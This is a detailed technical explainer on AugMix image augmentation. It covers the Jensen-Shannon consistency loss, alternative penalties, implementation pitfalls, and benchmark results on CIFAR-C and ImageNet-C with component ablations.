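*AugMix* interprets the JSD in a way that leads to the same number. If we pick one of the three predictions at random and draw a class from it, the JSD is the average amount of information that the class gives about which prediction it came from. With only three possibilities, this is at most $\log 3$ nats. The JSD reaches this limit when no two predictions give any probability to the same class, for example when the network is certain of "cat" on one version, "dog" on another and "truck" on the last.

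With three classes the two limits are equal. With two classes the lower limit is $\log 2 = 0.69$, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't reach it. Its maximum is 0.64, which occurs when two predictions assign probability 1 to one class and the third assigns probability 1 to the other.

At $\lambda = 12$, one image can therefore add at most 13.2 to the loss, however many classes there are. A limit of $\log K$ would allow 83 on ImageNet. The lower limit reduces the effect of the occasional blended image that no longer shows the object, even if the predictions disagree completely. An average JSD above 1.10, before multiplication by $\lambda$, must come from a bug in the code.

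### Why agreement alone is not enough

A network that returns the same probabilities for every image has a JSD of zero without learning anything, because its three predictions always match. The JSD uses no labels, so this network scores as well as one that recognises every object in every version.

The cross-entropy term discourages the network from making the same prediction for every image. When all classes are equally common, the best constant prediction gives each class probability $1/K$, and its cross-entropy is $\log K$ on every image, which is 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet. To get below this value, the network has to make different predictions for different images. Among networks that do so, the Jensen-Shannon penalty favours those whose predictions change least under the random operations.

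This protection depends on the size of $\lambda$. Consider a network that classifies every original perfectly, with a cross-entropy of zero, but whose three predictions have an average JSD of $d$. Its total loss is $\lambda d$, which is higher than the constant network's $\log K$ whenever $d$ exceeds $\log K/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 12$ that threshold is 0.58 for ImageNet, 0.19 for CIFAR-10 and 0.06 for a task with two balanced classes. Training won't necessarily collapse above the threshold, because gradient descent doesn't compare finished networks. But a weight of 12 is relatively much heavier with few classes, so it is worth trying smaller values too when training a two-class detector.

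Collapse does happen with other consistency penalties. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested several in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, and warn that a heavy weight pushes a network towards giving every image the same internal representation. One test used a KL penalty on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and removed fine texture from the images. Accuracy averaged 68.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points. Two normal runs at about 98% and one at about 10%, the level of guessing, would produce those figures.

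### Other ways to measure disagreement

Wang and colleagues recommend a different penalty from the JSD, the squared L2 distance between logits, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of raw scores. The choice matters most when the network is confident. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) both give the first class a probability above 0.9999, so their JSD is almost zero, but their squared L2 distance is 100. The L2 penalty therefore keeps reducing the difference between logits even when the probabilities already agree, and it has no upper limit.

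They tested a small network, LeNet, on MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They altered the images in three ways: removing fine texture, rotating by up to 60 degrees, and changing contrast, including turning the image into a negative. For each alteration, they trained the network on the originals and one extreme version, such as the 60-degree rotation. The test also included the intermediate versions, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. For each penalty, they tried eight weights between 0.0000001 and 1 and kept the one with the best result on this test.

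The table gives this worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. L1 adds up the absolute differences between scores, and cosine similarity compares the direction of the two lists of scores. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one batch of outputs would have to move to match another. The discriminator is a small network that learns to distinguish the outputs for original images from those for altered images.

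| Penalty | Texture | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, augmentation only | 76.5% | 49.0% | 77.7% |
| L1 | 79.1% | 50.7% | 83.1% |
| Squared L2 | 79.4% | 51.1% | 83.4% |
| Cosine similarity | 76.8% | 47.0% | 80.7% |
| KL divergence | 75.6% | 46.6% | 79.5% |
| Wasserstein distance | 76.8% | 49.4% | 82.8% |
| Discriminator | 77.3% | 47.7% | 80.8% |

Squared L2 comes first in all three columns, but its lead over L1 is at most 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs for rotation and contrast. Squared L2 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 86.3% with augmentation alone to 82.0% in the texture test, and from 81.1% to 78.1% in the rotation test. On MNIST, cosine similarity did slightly better than squared L2 for both texture and contrast.

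These results don't show that squared L2 would improve AugMix, because Wang and colleagues did not test AugMix's three-way JSD, although they mention it among existing methods. KL divergence is the most similar penalty in the table, and it did worse than no penalty in two columns. However, Wang and colleagues applied the penalties mainly to logits, while KL divergence is defined for probabilities, so its weak results are poor evidence about a JSD computed on softmax outputs.

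They also report that penalties on the softmax probabilities gave substantially worse results than penalties on logits, which would count against the JSD if it held generally. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the detailed figures and shows that the size of the difference depends on the task. With a squared L2 penalty, worst-case accuracy on rotated MNIST digits was 95.3% using logits and 93.9% using probabilities. On digits with altered texture, it was 99.0% for both.

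The 2020 version includes a more direct comparison on ImageNet-C. The best method there has an mCE of 64.6, against the 68.4 published for AugMix. It uses the squared L2 penalty and, at each step, picks whichever version of the image currently gives the highest loss. The two methods differ in much more than the penalty:

- The altered images are photographs without their fine detail, which makes them look blurred, and four of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are blurs.
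- The 64.6 came after extra fine-tuning at lower learning rates.
- With a fixed alteration in place of the worst one, adding the L2 penalty lowered the mCE only from 76.3 to 75.6.

The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the L2 distance from the effects of the images and the longer training. A fair test would keep AugMix's blended images, replace only the JSD, and tune the weight of each penalty separately, because a squared distance between logits and a JSD are on very different scales.

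A second line of work compares the losses of two images instead of their predictions. Data augmented loss invariant regularization, or DAIR, comes from Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*. It trains on the labelled original and the labelled altered image, with cross-entropies $\ell$ and $\tilde\ell$, and adds the penalty

$$\left(\sqrt{\ell} - \sqrt{\tilde{\ell}}\,\right)^2$$

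In the worked example, the cross-entropy is 0.223 for the original and 0.916 for the second blended image, so the DAIR penalty for that pair is 0.235. This penalty depends only on the probability of the correct class. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on both images, but the remaining 0.4 goes to "dog" on one and "truck" on the other, DAIR adds nothing, while the JSD would penalise the difference.

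Huang and colleagues also tested whether such penalties are needed, using rotated MNIST digits. DAIR and a KL penalty both beat augmentation alone when training rotations covered only 0 to 30 degrees and test rotations covered the full circle. No penalty helped when training rotations also covered the full circle. They suspect this is true in general, and that a network trained with well-designed augmentation may already be stable enough.

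Their own results on photographs count against that generalisation. The ImageNet-9 background challenge tests whether a network recognises an object when its background is replaced. They trained on images with random backgrounds and tested on the same kind of image, among others.

| Training | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 64.0% | 58.1% |
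| With KL penalty | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| With DAIR | 72.9% | 63.5% |

Here the KL penalty added 7.3 points even though the augmentation matched the test. Rotated digits are an easy task, and augmentation alone does very well on them, so there may have been little left to gain. AugMix is closer to the test with limited rotations, because the test corruptions are deliberately excluded from its training operations.

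In another experiment, a consistency penalty reduced accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained a language model to keep track of what a user wants during a conversation, such as a booking in a particular town. Their augmentation scrambled place names, which changed the correct output. Augmentation raised accuracy from 54.8% to 59.2%, but adding a KL penalty, which penalizes differences between the outputs for the two versions, cut it to 51.2%. DAIR, which penalizes differences in loss instead, reached 60.0%, because two different correct outputs can have equally low losses. AugMix also penalizes differences between outputs, so its operations must not change the label.

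The JSD can also replace the cross-entropy. Englesson and Azizpour, in *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, use it to compare predictions with labels when some of the training labels are wrong. They show that an adjustable setting moves the loss between cross-entropy and mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to bad labels but harder to train with. They then extend the loss to several distributions, as AugMix does, after finding that networks trained with cross-entropy are less consistent around mislabelled images. AugMix still uses cross-entropy to compare the prediction with the label, so a mislabelled image can produce a very large loss.

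### What the loss costs to compute

The three predictions require three forward passes, or runs of the network from pixels to probabilities. The gradient flows back through all three, so the backward computation also triples. The program usually stacks the originals and both sets of blended images into one batch, runs the network once, and splits the output into three. A batch of 256 photographs becomes 768 network inputs and needs roughly three times the memory for intermediate results.

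Hendrycks and colleagues chose to use three predictions based on experiments. Comparing the original with only one blended image, which needs two passes per photograph, worked less well. Adding a third blended image, which needs four passes, gave only a marginal gain.

Image processing also adds time to training. A chain contains two operations on average, so two blended images with three chains each require about 12 operations per photograph. These usually run on the main processor while the graphics processor trains the network, and the graphics processor may have to wait for them to finish. According to MosaicML's documentation, the recommended settings made training take 1.1 to 10 times as long, depending on the hardware and the model. MosaicML's version makes only one blended image per photograph, so the full method would need twice as much of this processing.

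*AugMix* describes the method as adding "limited computational overhead". That is fair compared with AutoAugment's search or with adversarial training, which the paper says tends to make training about ten times as long, but it is misleading for someone who currently trains on one version of each image and has no spare computing time.

### Training settings

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Hendrycks and colleagues used these lengths:

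| Network | Data | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 100 |
| DenseNet, ResNeXt | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 200 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 180 |

Training on ImageNet for 180 epochs with three versions of each of the 1.2 million photographs takes about 650 million network inputs, six times the roughly 108 million needed for 90 epochs on single images. AutoAugment was also trained for 180 epochs in the AugMix paper's ImageNet comparison, but the paper does not report that length for the other methods. A fair comparison on a new dataset should use the same number of epochs for the baseline, and ideally include a baseline with the same total computing time.

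For the CIFAR networks, the learning rate, which scales each parameter change, starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. For ImageNet, the learning rate rises gradually over the first five epochs to a value proportional to the batch size. That batch size counts photographs, so tripling the network inputs does not require tripling the learning rate.

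The AugMix paper and the instructions published with its code give different values for DenseNet's weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step to discourage overfitting. The paper gives 0.0005 for every CIFAR method except Mixup, while the instructions set it to 0.0001 for DenseNet. Someone reproducing the DenseNet results should try the command in the instructions first, since Hendrycks and colleagues present it as the recipe used for the paper.

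Those instructions also describe a switch, `--no-jsd`, that turns off the consistency loss for faster training "at the cost of slightly lower performance". The program then uses AugmentAndMix alone and trains on one labelled blended image per photograph. Setting $\lambda$ to zero in the full method is very different, because the cross-entropy still uses only the originals. The blended images then have almost no influence on the network, and the result is close to standard training with three times the computation.

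### Libraries that leave out the loss

Several libraries offer an AugMix that only produces the blended images. PyTorch's AugMix class takes an image and settings such as severity and the number of chains, and returns an image. It has no $\lambda$ and cannot compute the consistency loss, because it doesn't receive the network's predictions. A training script that adds this class to its image transformations and changes nothing else runs AugmentAndMix without the consistency loss.

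MosaicML deliberately left out the loss because, according to its documentation, it triples the number of samples in each update. The company correctly calls what remains AugmentAndMix. In its own tests, AugmentAndMix raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by about 0.5%, compared with the 1.5% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for the full method.

A missing consistency loss is easy to overlook because training runs normally and the network often improves. The clearest sign is that the network receives one input per photograph in the batch, as with AugmentAndMix, instead of the three used in the full method. A training log with only one loss, or a configuration file with no value for $\lambda$, also suggests the loss is missing. Published "AugMix" results obtained through one of these libraries probably reflect only the blending, which on CIFAR-10-C leaves out about two points of improvement.

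timm supplies both halves, but the user has to connect them. Its loss function assumes that the first third of the batch holds the originals and the other two thirds hold the blended versions in the same order. If the data loader still sends ordinary batches, the function cuts them into thirds anyway and penalises the network for giving different answers to unrelated photographs. A built-in check stops the program if the batch size is not a multiple of three, so a batch of 256 produces an error, but a batch of 96 passes. The network then trains on a third of the labels while the penalty pushes it towards constant predictions. Accuracy stays very low and the cross-entropy stays near $\log K$.

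### Errors in the loss itself

The worked example makes a convenient test for anyone writing the loss. The correct function returns 0.064 for those three predictions. Four common errors behave as follows:

| Error | Value returned | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over classes as well as images | 0.021 | On ImageNet, a weight of 12 acts like 0.012 |
| Adding the three KL values without dividing by three | 0.191 | A weight of 12 acts like 36 |
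| Computing KL from $M$ to each prediction instead of the reverse | 0.072 | The penalty has no upper limit |
| Treating the three predictions as constants when computing gradients | 0.064 | The penalty has no effect |

The first error comes from the default setting of PyTorch's KL function, which averages over every element. timm's code avoids it by using the option that divides only by the number of images. The third error comes from the function's unusual argument order, which puts the logarithm of $M$ first and the prediction second.

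The last error is the hardest to find, because the function returns the right value. If the program holds the three predictions fixed and lets only $M$ vary, a small change $dM$ alters the JSD by

$$-\sum_c \frac{M_c}{M_c}\,dM_c = -\sum_c dM_c = 0$$

If the predictions are held fixed and gradients flow only through $M$, the gradient of the consistency loss is zero because the probabilities in $M$ always add up to one. The logged penalty still looks sensible but doesn't affect the parameters, so the network performs like one with standard training. Holding $M$ fixed and letting the predictions vary gives the same gradient as the full formula. A direct test is to switch off the cross-entropy, weight decay and momentum for a few steps and see whether the parameters still change.

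timm's function also replaces any value in $M$ below 0.0000001 with that number before taking the logarithm. Without this safeguard, a class whose probability rounds to zero on all three images would produce the logarithm of zero, and the loss could turn into an undefined value that ruins the run.

Mistakes in preparing the images can also weaken or distort the penalty. If the program crops each version separately, instead of cropping the photograph once at the start, the penalty also measures the difference between crops, and one crop may miss the object. If a seeding error gives both blended versions the same random draws, their predictions match on every image, and the third forward pass adds no information.

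A disappointing ImageNet-C score may come from the evaluation code rather than from training. The code can be checked on the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues released, which was trained with AugMix for 180 epochs. Google Research's ImageNet script can score this model directly, since it takes the location of ImageNet-C as an input. The model should reach 77.53% accuracy on clean images and an mCE of 65.3. The paper reports nearly the same clean accuracy but an mCE of 68.4, about three points worse, so the result for the released weights should be compared with 65.3.

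## Measured gains on ImageNet-C and the CIFAR corruption tests

AugMix cuts the error of standard training by more than half on CIFAR-10-C and by just under a third on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C it lowers the mCE by about 15%. These results date from 2019 to 2021, and newer methods have outperformed them, but most claims about AugMix still rely on them.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

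Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on four network designs and used the same AugMix settings for both datasets. The table gives error rates averaged over the four networks. Cutout blanks out a random square of each image, and CutMix pastes a patch of one photograph into another. The asterisk marks a modified version of AutoAugment, from which they removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

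| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4% | 29.0% | 55.6% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 55.5% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| AutoAugment* | 5.0% | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 38.3% |

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix reduced error relative to standard training by three times as much as Mixup, the best of the other methods. Better accuracy on clean images can't explain that gain, since Cutout and CutMix had slightly lower clean error than AugMix but did worse than standard training on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training reduced corruption error by less than two points and more than tripled clean error.

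All four networks improved by similar amounts, between 15.7 and 18.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and between 13.7 and 19.7 on CIFAR-100-C. The oldest design, the All Convolutional Network, ended with the highest error on both test sets. It was also the only one whose clean error rose, from 6.1% to 6.5%. On CIFAR-10-C, error fell for every corruption at every severity.

The introduction to the AugMix paper gives slightly different average errors, falling from 28.4% to 12.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 54.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100-C. These are within a tenth of a point of the averages for the three networks other than DenseNet, and probably come from an earlier draft. The averages for all four networks are better to quote.

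An independent programmer's GitHub project, *Pytorch Implementation of AugMix (ICLR2020)*, reproduced the CIFAR-100 result. It lists CIFAR-100-C error of 55.0% for the baseline and 36.0% for AugMix, close to the 53.3% and 35.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for their Wide ResNet. Clean CIFAR-100 error, which the AugMix paper omits, was 25.7% for the baseline and 23.2% for AugMix. Training for 100 epochs took 30 minutes for the baseline and 100 minutes for AugMix.

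### Results on ImageNet-C

For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and chose comparison methods suited to large photographs. Patch Uniform is their variant of Patch Gaussian. It uses uniform noise because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions. They tried 30 settings to tune it. MaxBlur pooling changes the network itself, smoothing its internal signals where it reduces their resolution.

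| Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 80.6 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5% | 74.3 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0% | 73.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 27.2% | 73.3 |
| AutoAugment* | 22.8% | 72.7 |
| AugMix | 22.4% | 68.4 |
| AugMix with Stylized ImageNet | 25.2% | 64.9 |

AugMix has the lowest clean error in the table and the lowest mCE of any single method, but its gain on ImageNet-C is much smaller than on CIFAR-10-C. An mCE of 68.4 converts to a plain error rate of about 54%, so a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix still misclassifies more than half of the corrupted images.

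The paper's text gives the mCE of the combination in the last row as 64.1, but the 15 corruption errors that Hendrycks and colleagues list for it average 64.9. Rounding each error to a whole number could shift that average by at most half a point, so 64.1 is almost certainly a mistake.

Adding Stylized ImageNet to AugMix raises clean error by 2.8 points and the corruption error for zoom blur from 66 to 72, although it lowers the error for snow from 75 to 66 and for pixelation from 69 to 60. On CIFAR, Yoo and Yoon found that adding a style-transfer method to AugMix raised overall error from 15.2% to 19.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 42.6% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100-C. They describe the combination as a notable gain, but they measure it against style transfer alone, which had errors of 30.5% and 70.9%. Anyone already using AugMix would therefore benefit from testing stylization on their own data before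 adopting it.

AugMix also improved calibration. On CIFAR-10-C, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the four networks, fell from 23.0% to 8.5%. On ImageNet-C, the gap stayed nearly steady as the corruptions grew more severe, even though the networks made more mistakes.

### Why two pairs of ImageNet scores circulate

A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues published a second set of scores in the ImageNet-R paper, with a standard ResNet-50 at 76.7 and AugMix at 65.3. The clean errors in that paper, 23.9% for the baseline and 22.5% for AugMix, barely differ from those in the AugMix paper.

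The appendix to the ImageNet-R paper largely explains why there are two baselines. It lists further ResNets trained "with a different codebase", including a ResNet-50 that scored 80.6, exactly the baseline in the AugMix paper. The ResNet-152 from that codebase scored 74.0, against 69.3 for the ResNet-152 in the ImageNet-R paper's full results. Standard networks from the other codebase therefore scored about four to five points worse. The appendix doesn't identify which difference in the code caused this.

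Each pair is consistent within itself, and the two agree fairly well on the size of the gain, 12.2 points in the first and 11.4 in the second. Mixing them gives a wrong answer:

- From 80.6 to 65.3 is an apparent gain of 15.3 points, which overstates the effect by a quarter or more.
- From 76.7 to 68.4 is an apparent gain of 8.3 points, which understates it by about as much.

The first mistake is easy to make. The instructions Hendrycks and colleagues published with the code list the released model's 65.3 without a baseline, and they link to the paper, where the baseline is 80.6.

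### How the gain varies by corruption

AugMix lowers all 15 corruption errors in both pairs, but by very different amounts.

| Corruption | AugMix paper | Drop | ImageNet-R paper | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 79 to 65 | 14 | 80 to 67 | 13 |
| Shot noise | 80 to 66 | 14 | 82 to 66 | 16 |
| Impulse noise | 82 to 67 | 15 | 83 to 68 | 15 |
| Defocus blur | 82 to 70 | 12 | 75 to 64 | 11 |
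| Glass blur | 90 to 80 | 10 | 89 to 79 | 10 |
| Motion blur | 84 to 66 | 18 | 78 to 59 | 19 |
| Zoom blur | 80 to 66 | 14 | 80 to 64 | 16 |
| Snow | 86 to 75 | 11 | 78 to 69 | 9 |
| Frost | 81 to 72 | 9 | 75 to 68 | 7 |
| Fog | 75 to 67 | 8 | 66 to 65 | 1 |
| Brightness | 65 to 58 | 7 | 57 to 54 | 3 |
| Contrast | 79 to 58 | 21 | 71 to 57 | 14 |
| Elastic | 91 to 79 | 12 | 85 to 74 | 11 |
| Pixelation | 77 to 69 | 8 | 77 to 60 | 17 |
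| JPEG | 80 to 69 | 11 | 77 to 66 | 11 |

Both pairs show large gains on motion blur. In the second pair, the network's plain error rate falls from 61% to 46% on motion-blurred images, but only from 54% to 53% on foggy ones. Gains are smallest on the weather corruptions in both pairs, averaging 8.8 points in the first and 5.0 in the second. Gains on the other three families average 13 to 15 points in each pair.

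The first pair shows larger gains for fog and contrast because its baseline is worse there. The two standard networks differ by 9 points on fog and 8 on contrast, but the two AugMix networks differ by only 2 and 1. For pixelation, both baselines score 77, but the second AugMix network does 9 points better than the first. A claim that AugMix helps, or doesn't help, with one corruption should therefore rest on both columns. Both columns support the claim that AugMix helps with motion blur and the three noises, but they don't support the same claim for fog. Anyone building a classifier for foggy roads should expect little from AugMix until they have measured it on their own images.

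The three noise corruptions supply about a quarter of AugMix's improvement, compared with nearly three quarters for training on speckle noise.

### Whether the baseline trained for as long

On CIFAR, AugMix and the methods it was compared with trained for the same number of epochs, though not with the same amount of computation. The ImageNet comparison is weaker because only AutoAugment* is known to have trained for the same 180 epochs as AugMix. For the other methods, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a standard recipe, which normally runs for 90 epochs. The second pair of models probably has the same imbalance, since its AugMix model trained for 180 epochs and its baseline score of 76.7 matches the one Hendrycks and Dietterich had already published for an ordinary ResNet-50.

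Part of the drop of 11 or 12 points may therefore come from longer training. Neither paper includes a standard network trained for 180 epochs, so the size of that part is unknown. The closest substitute is AutoAugment*, which scored 72.7. AugMix beats it by 4.3 points, so the extra epochs can't account for the whole gain.

### AugMix as a baseline in 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared augmentation methods by training a ResNet-50 with each one for 90 epochs on the same learning-rate schedule, but it probably tested only half of AugMix. The last row of the table is a newer PyTorch recipe that combines several methods, including Mixup, CutMix and TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image.

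| Training of ResNet-50 | Epochs | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90 | 75.7% | 76.7 |
| RandAugment | 90 | 76.5% | 73.7 |
| AutoAugment | 90 | 76.4% | 73.2 |
| AugMix | 90 | 76.2% | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 90 | 76.7% | 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 90 | 76.7% | 70.3 |
| Newer PyTorch recipe | 600 | 80.7% | 66.5 |

AugMix gains 3.9 points here, about a third of its gain in the ImageNet-R paper, and ranks behind Mixup, which it beat by 11 points on CIFAR-10-C. Yang and colleagues built all these methods from standard PyTorch modules, and the only AugMix setting they list is a severity of 3. PyTorch's AugMix class cannot compute the consistency loss, so the 72.8 almost certainly comes from AugmentAndMix alone. The missing loss and the shorter training could each explain part of the smaller gain, but the study can't separate their effects. Its ranking can help someone choose between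 PyTorch's built-in options, but it doesn't show that Mixup is better than the full AugMix method.

The small gain also appears on other test sets. Yang and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions to ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs, and AugMix lowered the mCE from 83.1 to 79.6. On ImageNet-3DCC, a set of 12 corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects, the mCE fell from 73.2 to 70.3.

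The 600-epoch recipe shows how much ordinary training has improved since 2019. Its mCE of 66.5 is better than the 68.4 that was a record when Hendrycks and colleagues published AugMix, and its clean accuracy is about three points above that of the released AugMix model. However, its strengths differ from AugMix's. The comparison below uses the AugMix scores from the ImageNet-R paper, whose baseline of 76.7 matches Yang and colleagues'.

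| Corruption | AugMix, 180 epochs | Newer recipe, 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 65 | 49 |
| Brightness | 54 | 46 |
| Contrast | 57 | 46 |
| Gaussian noise | 67 | 68 |
| Zoom blur | 64 | 72 |
| Motion blur | 59 | 74 |
| Pixelation | 60 | 81 |

The newer recipe does well on fog and brightness, where AugMix gained least, but does worse than a standard ResNet-50 on pixelation. Comparisons across papers are risky, as the two baselines showed, but differences of 15 and 21 points are too large to dismiss. AugMix may still be the better choice for a camera that moves or has low resolution.

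Yang and colleagues use AugMix mainly as a base for their own method. During the first few epochs, the method finds the filters in the network's earliest layers whose outputs change least when the image changes. It keeps half of these filters, replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies, and then leaves the whole set fixed. Adding the method to AugMix lowered the mCE from 72.8 to 68.1, but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. By default, the method chooses the filters using images with altered contrast and added noise. Both changes resemble corruptions in the test, which may explain some of the extra gain.

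### Other studies from 2025 and 2026

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) also used the full method as a baseline in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, with the original paper's severity and consistency-loss settings. They trained a Wide ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they fine-tuned networks that others had trained. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 50 epochs and, for 30 epochs, a vision transformer, which compares patches of the image with one another. Scores from such short fine-tuning aren't comparable with the 180-epoch results above.

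Wiemann and colleagues' own method adds impulse or Gaussian noise to every training image for one whole epoch out of about every five, and it worked best when combined with another augmentation method. Both types of noise are among the 15 test corruptions, so under the benchmark's rules the noise scores don't count as evidence about unseen corruptions. A fair comparison with AugMix would leave out those scores.

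The best results on the CIFAR tests are now well ahead of AugMix's. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports accuracies of 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, or errors of 6.5% and 25.1%. The best AugMix network in 2019, a ResNeXt, had errors of 10.9% and 34.9%. The newer method uses a million images from a generative model and repaints some of the training images in the styles of paintings, so it needs two more neural networks than AugMix.

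Medical images are a harder test of whether the benefit carries over, because they look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, compared AugMix with six other ways of training on three datasets:

- 6,432 chest X-rays, which a ResNet-18 sorted into COVID-19, pneumonia and normal
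- 9,173 mammograms, which a ResNet-50 checked for breast cancer
- 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos, which a ResNet-18 sorted into the same three classes as the X-rays

Five models were trained per method and tested on images with altered contrast. The measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The scores appear as bar charts without printed values, so only the order of the methods is usable.

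On X-rays, AugMix and DataAug were the most robust to the change in contrast. DataAug is a simpler method that trains on labelled images with altered contrast and has no consistency loss. On ultrasound, AugMix was more robust to the change than the method Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose, which adds adversarial images to an AugMix-style loss, but it did worse than that method on unaltered images. DataAug overfitted the ultrasound data, and the researchers left it out of those results.

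Unlike in the ImageNet tests, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues put the same contrast changes into AugMix's training images that they used in the test, so the networks had already seen the shift. The study therefore measures how well a consistency loss prepares a network for a known change, not an unknown one. AugMix still did worse than DataAug on the high-contrast mammograms, even though it trained on two high-contrast versions of each image. A hospital that knows how its next scanner will differ may get better results by training on labelled examples of that difference.

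## Which part of AugMix produces the gain: random operations, blending or the loss

On CIFAR, random operations account for more than half of AugMix's gain, and blending contributes more of the remainder than the consistency loss does. On ImageNet photographs, the loss appears to matter much more, though fewer experiments there test the components separately.

### Separating the parts on CIFAR

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a 40-2 Wide ResNet, which has 40 layers at twice the basic width, with and without blending and with and without the consistency loss. When blending is off, each photograph goes through a single random chain and the result isn't mixed with anything. They call this Random AutoAugment*, and it uses the same nine operations as AugMix and draws a new strength each time.

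| Error rate | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, single chains | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C, blended images | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, single chains | 43.6% | 40.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C, blended images | 39.8% | 35.9% |

Standard training gives 26.9% error on CIFAR-10-C and 53.3% on CIFAR-100-C. All eight results in the table include random operations, because blending and the Jensen-Shannon loss have no effect without them. Blending identical copies of an image returns the original, and identical images give identical predictions, so the loss is zero.

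Subtracting one result from another gives the points of error that each part removes:

| Part | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Random chains, compared with standard training | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Blending, without the loss | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Blending, with the loss | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Loss, without blending | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Loss, with blending | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Everything together | 15.7 | 17.4 |

The share of the gain attributed to blending and to the loss depends on which is added first. Averaged over the two orders, random chains account for 63% of the gain on CIFAR-10-C, blending for 24% and the loss for 13%. On CIFAR-100-C the shares are 56%, 25% and 19%. Dropping the loss avoids the need for three network inputs per photograph and keeps 88% of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C and 78% on CIFAR-100-C.

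The large first improvement seems to come as much from variety as from the operations themselves. AutoAugment* had errors of 23.9% and 49.6% on the same network. Choosing the operations at random instead of by search lowered these errors by another 6.9 and 6.0 points. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoAugment, because its search optimized for accuracy on clean images and every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C was then removed from its policy.

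"Blending" in this experiment also covers two steps, mixing chains with each other and mixing the result with the original image, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. Qin and colleagues found that one chain beat three when training without the loss, which suggests that mixing in the original may provide most of the benefit.

### Whether blending and the loss overlap

On CIFAR-10-C, blending and the loss appear to reduce error independently when their effects are measured as proportions. The single-chain error is 17.0%. Blending alone removes 3.9 points, leaving 77% of that error, and the loss alone removes 2.3 points, leaving 86%. If the two worked independently, using both would leave about 67% of the error, or 11.3%, and the measured error is 11.2%. In percentage points they seem to overlap slightly, because together they remove 5.8 points, less than the 6.2-point sum of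 their separate reductions.

Blending and the loss seem to reinforce each other on CIFAR-100-C. Their separate effects add up to a 6.6-point reduction in error, but together they reduce it by 7.7 points. Combining the effects as proportional reductions also predicts a higher error (37.2%) than the measured 35.9%.

Neither pattern is secure, because Hendrycks and colleagues report one figure for each combination, without the spread between runs. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2024) give a rough idea of that spread in *NoisyMix*, where they trained AugMix with five random seeds on each of two networks. The best and worst runs differed by 1.0 and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10-C, and by 0.4 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100-C.

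The contributions of blending and the loss are larger than those differences, so both are probably real. But the overlap of 0.4 points and the reinforcement of 1.1 points could easily be chance, because each is calculated from four results and includes the random error of all four.

### Random chains on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues tested single random chains but did not publish results for the other combinations. The single random chains, listed as Random AutoAugment*, had an mCE of 76.1, compared with 80.6 for standard training and 68.4 for AugMix. Random chains therefore account for 4.5 of the 12.2 points by which AugMix reduces mCE, or 37%, well below their share on CIFAR.

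AutoAugment* also did better than random chains here, with an mCE of 72.7, the reverse of their order on CIFAR. Variety alone evidently isn't enough on larger photographs. However, Random AutoAugment* may have trained for only the standard 90 epochs, half as long as AugMix. If so, part of the remaining 7.7 points comes from longer training, not from blending or the loss.
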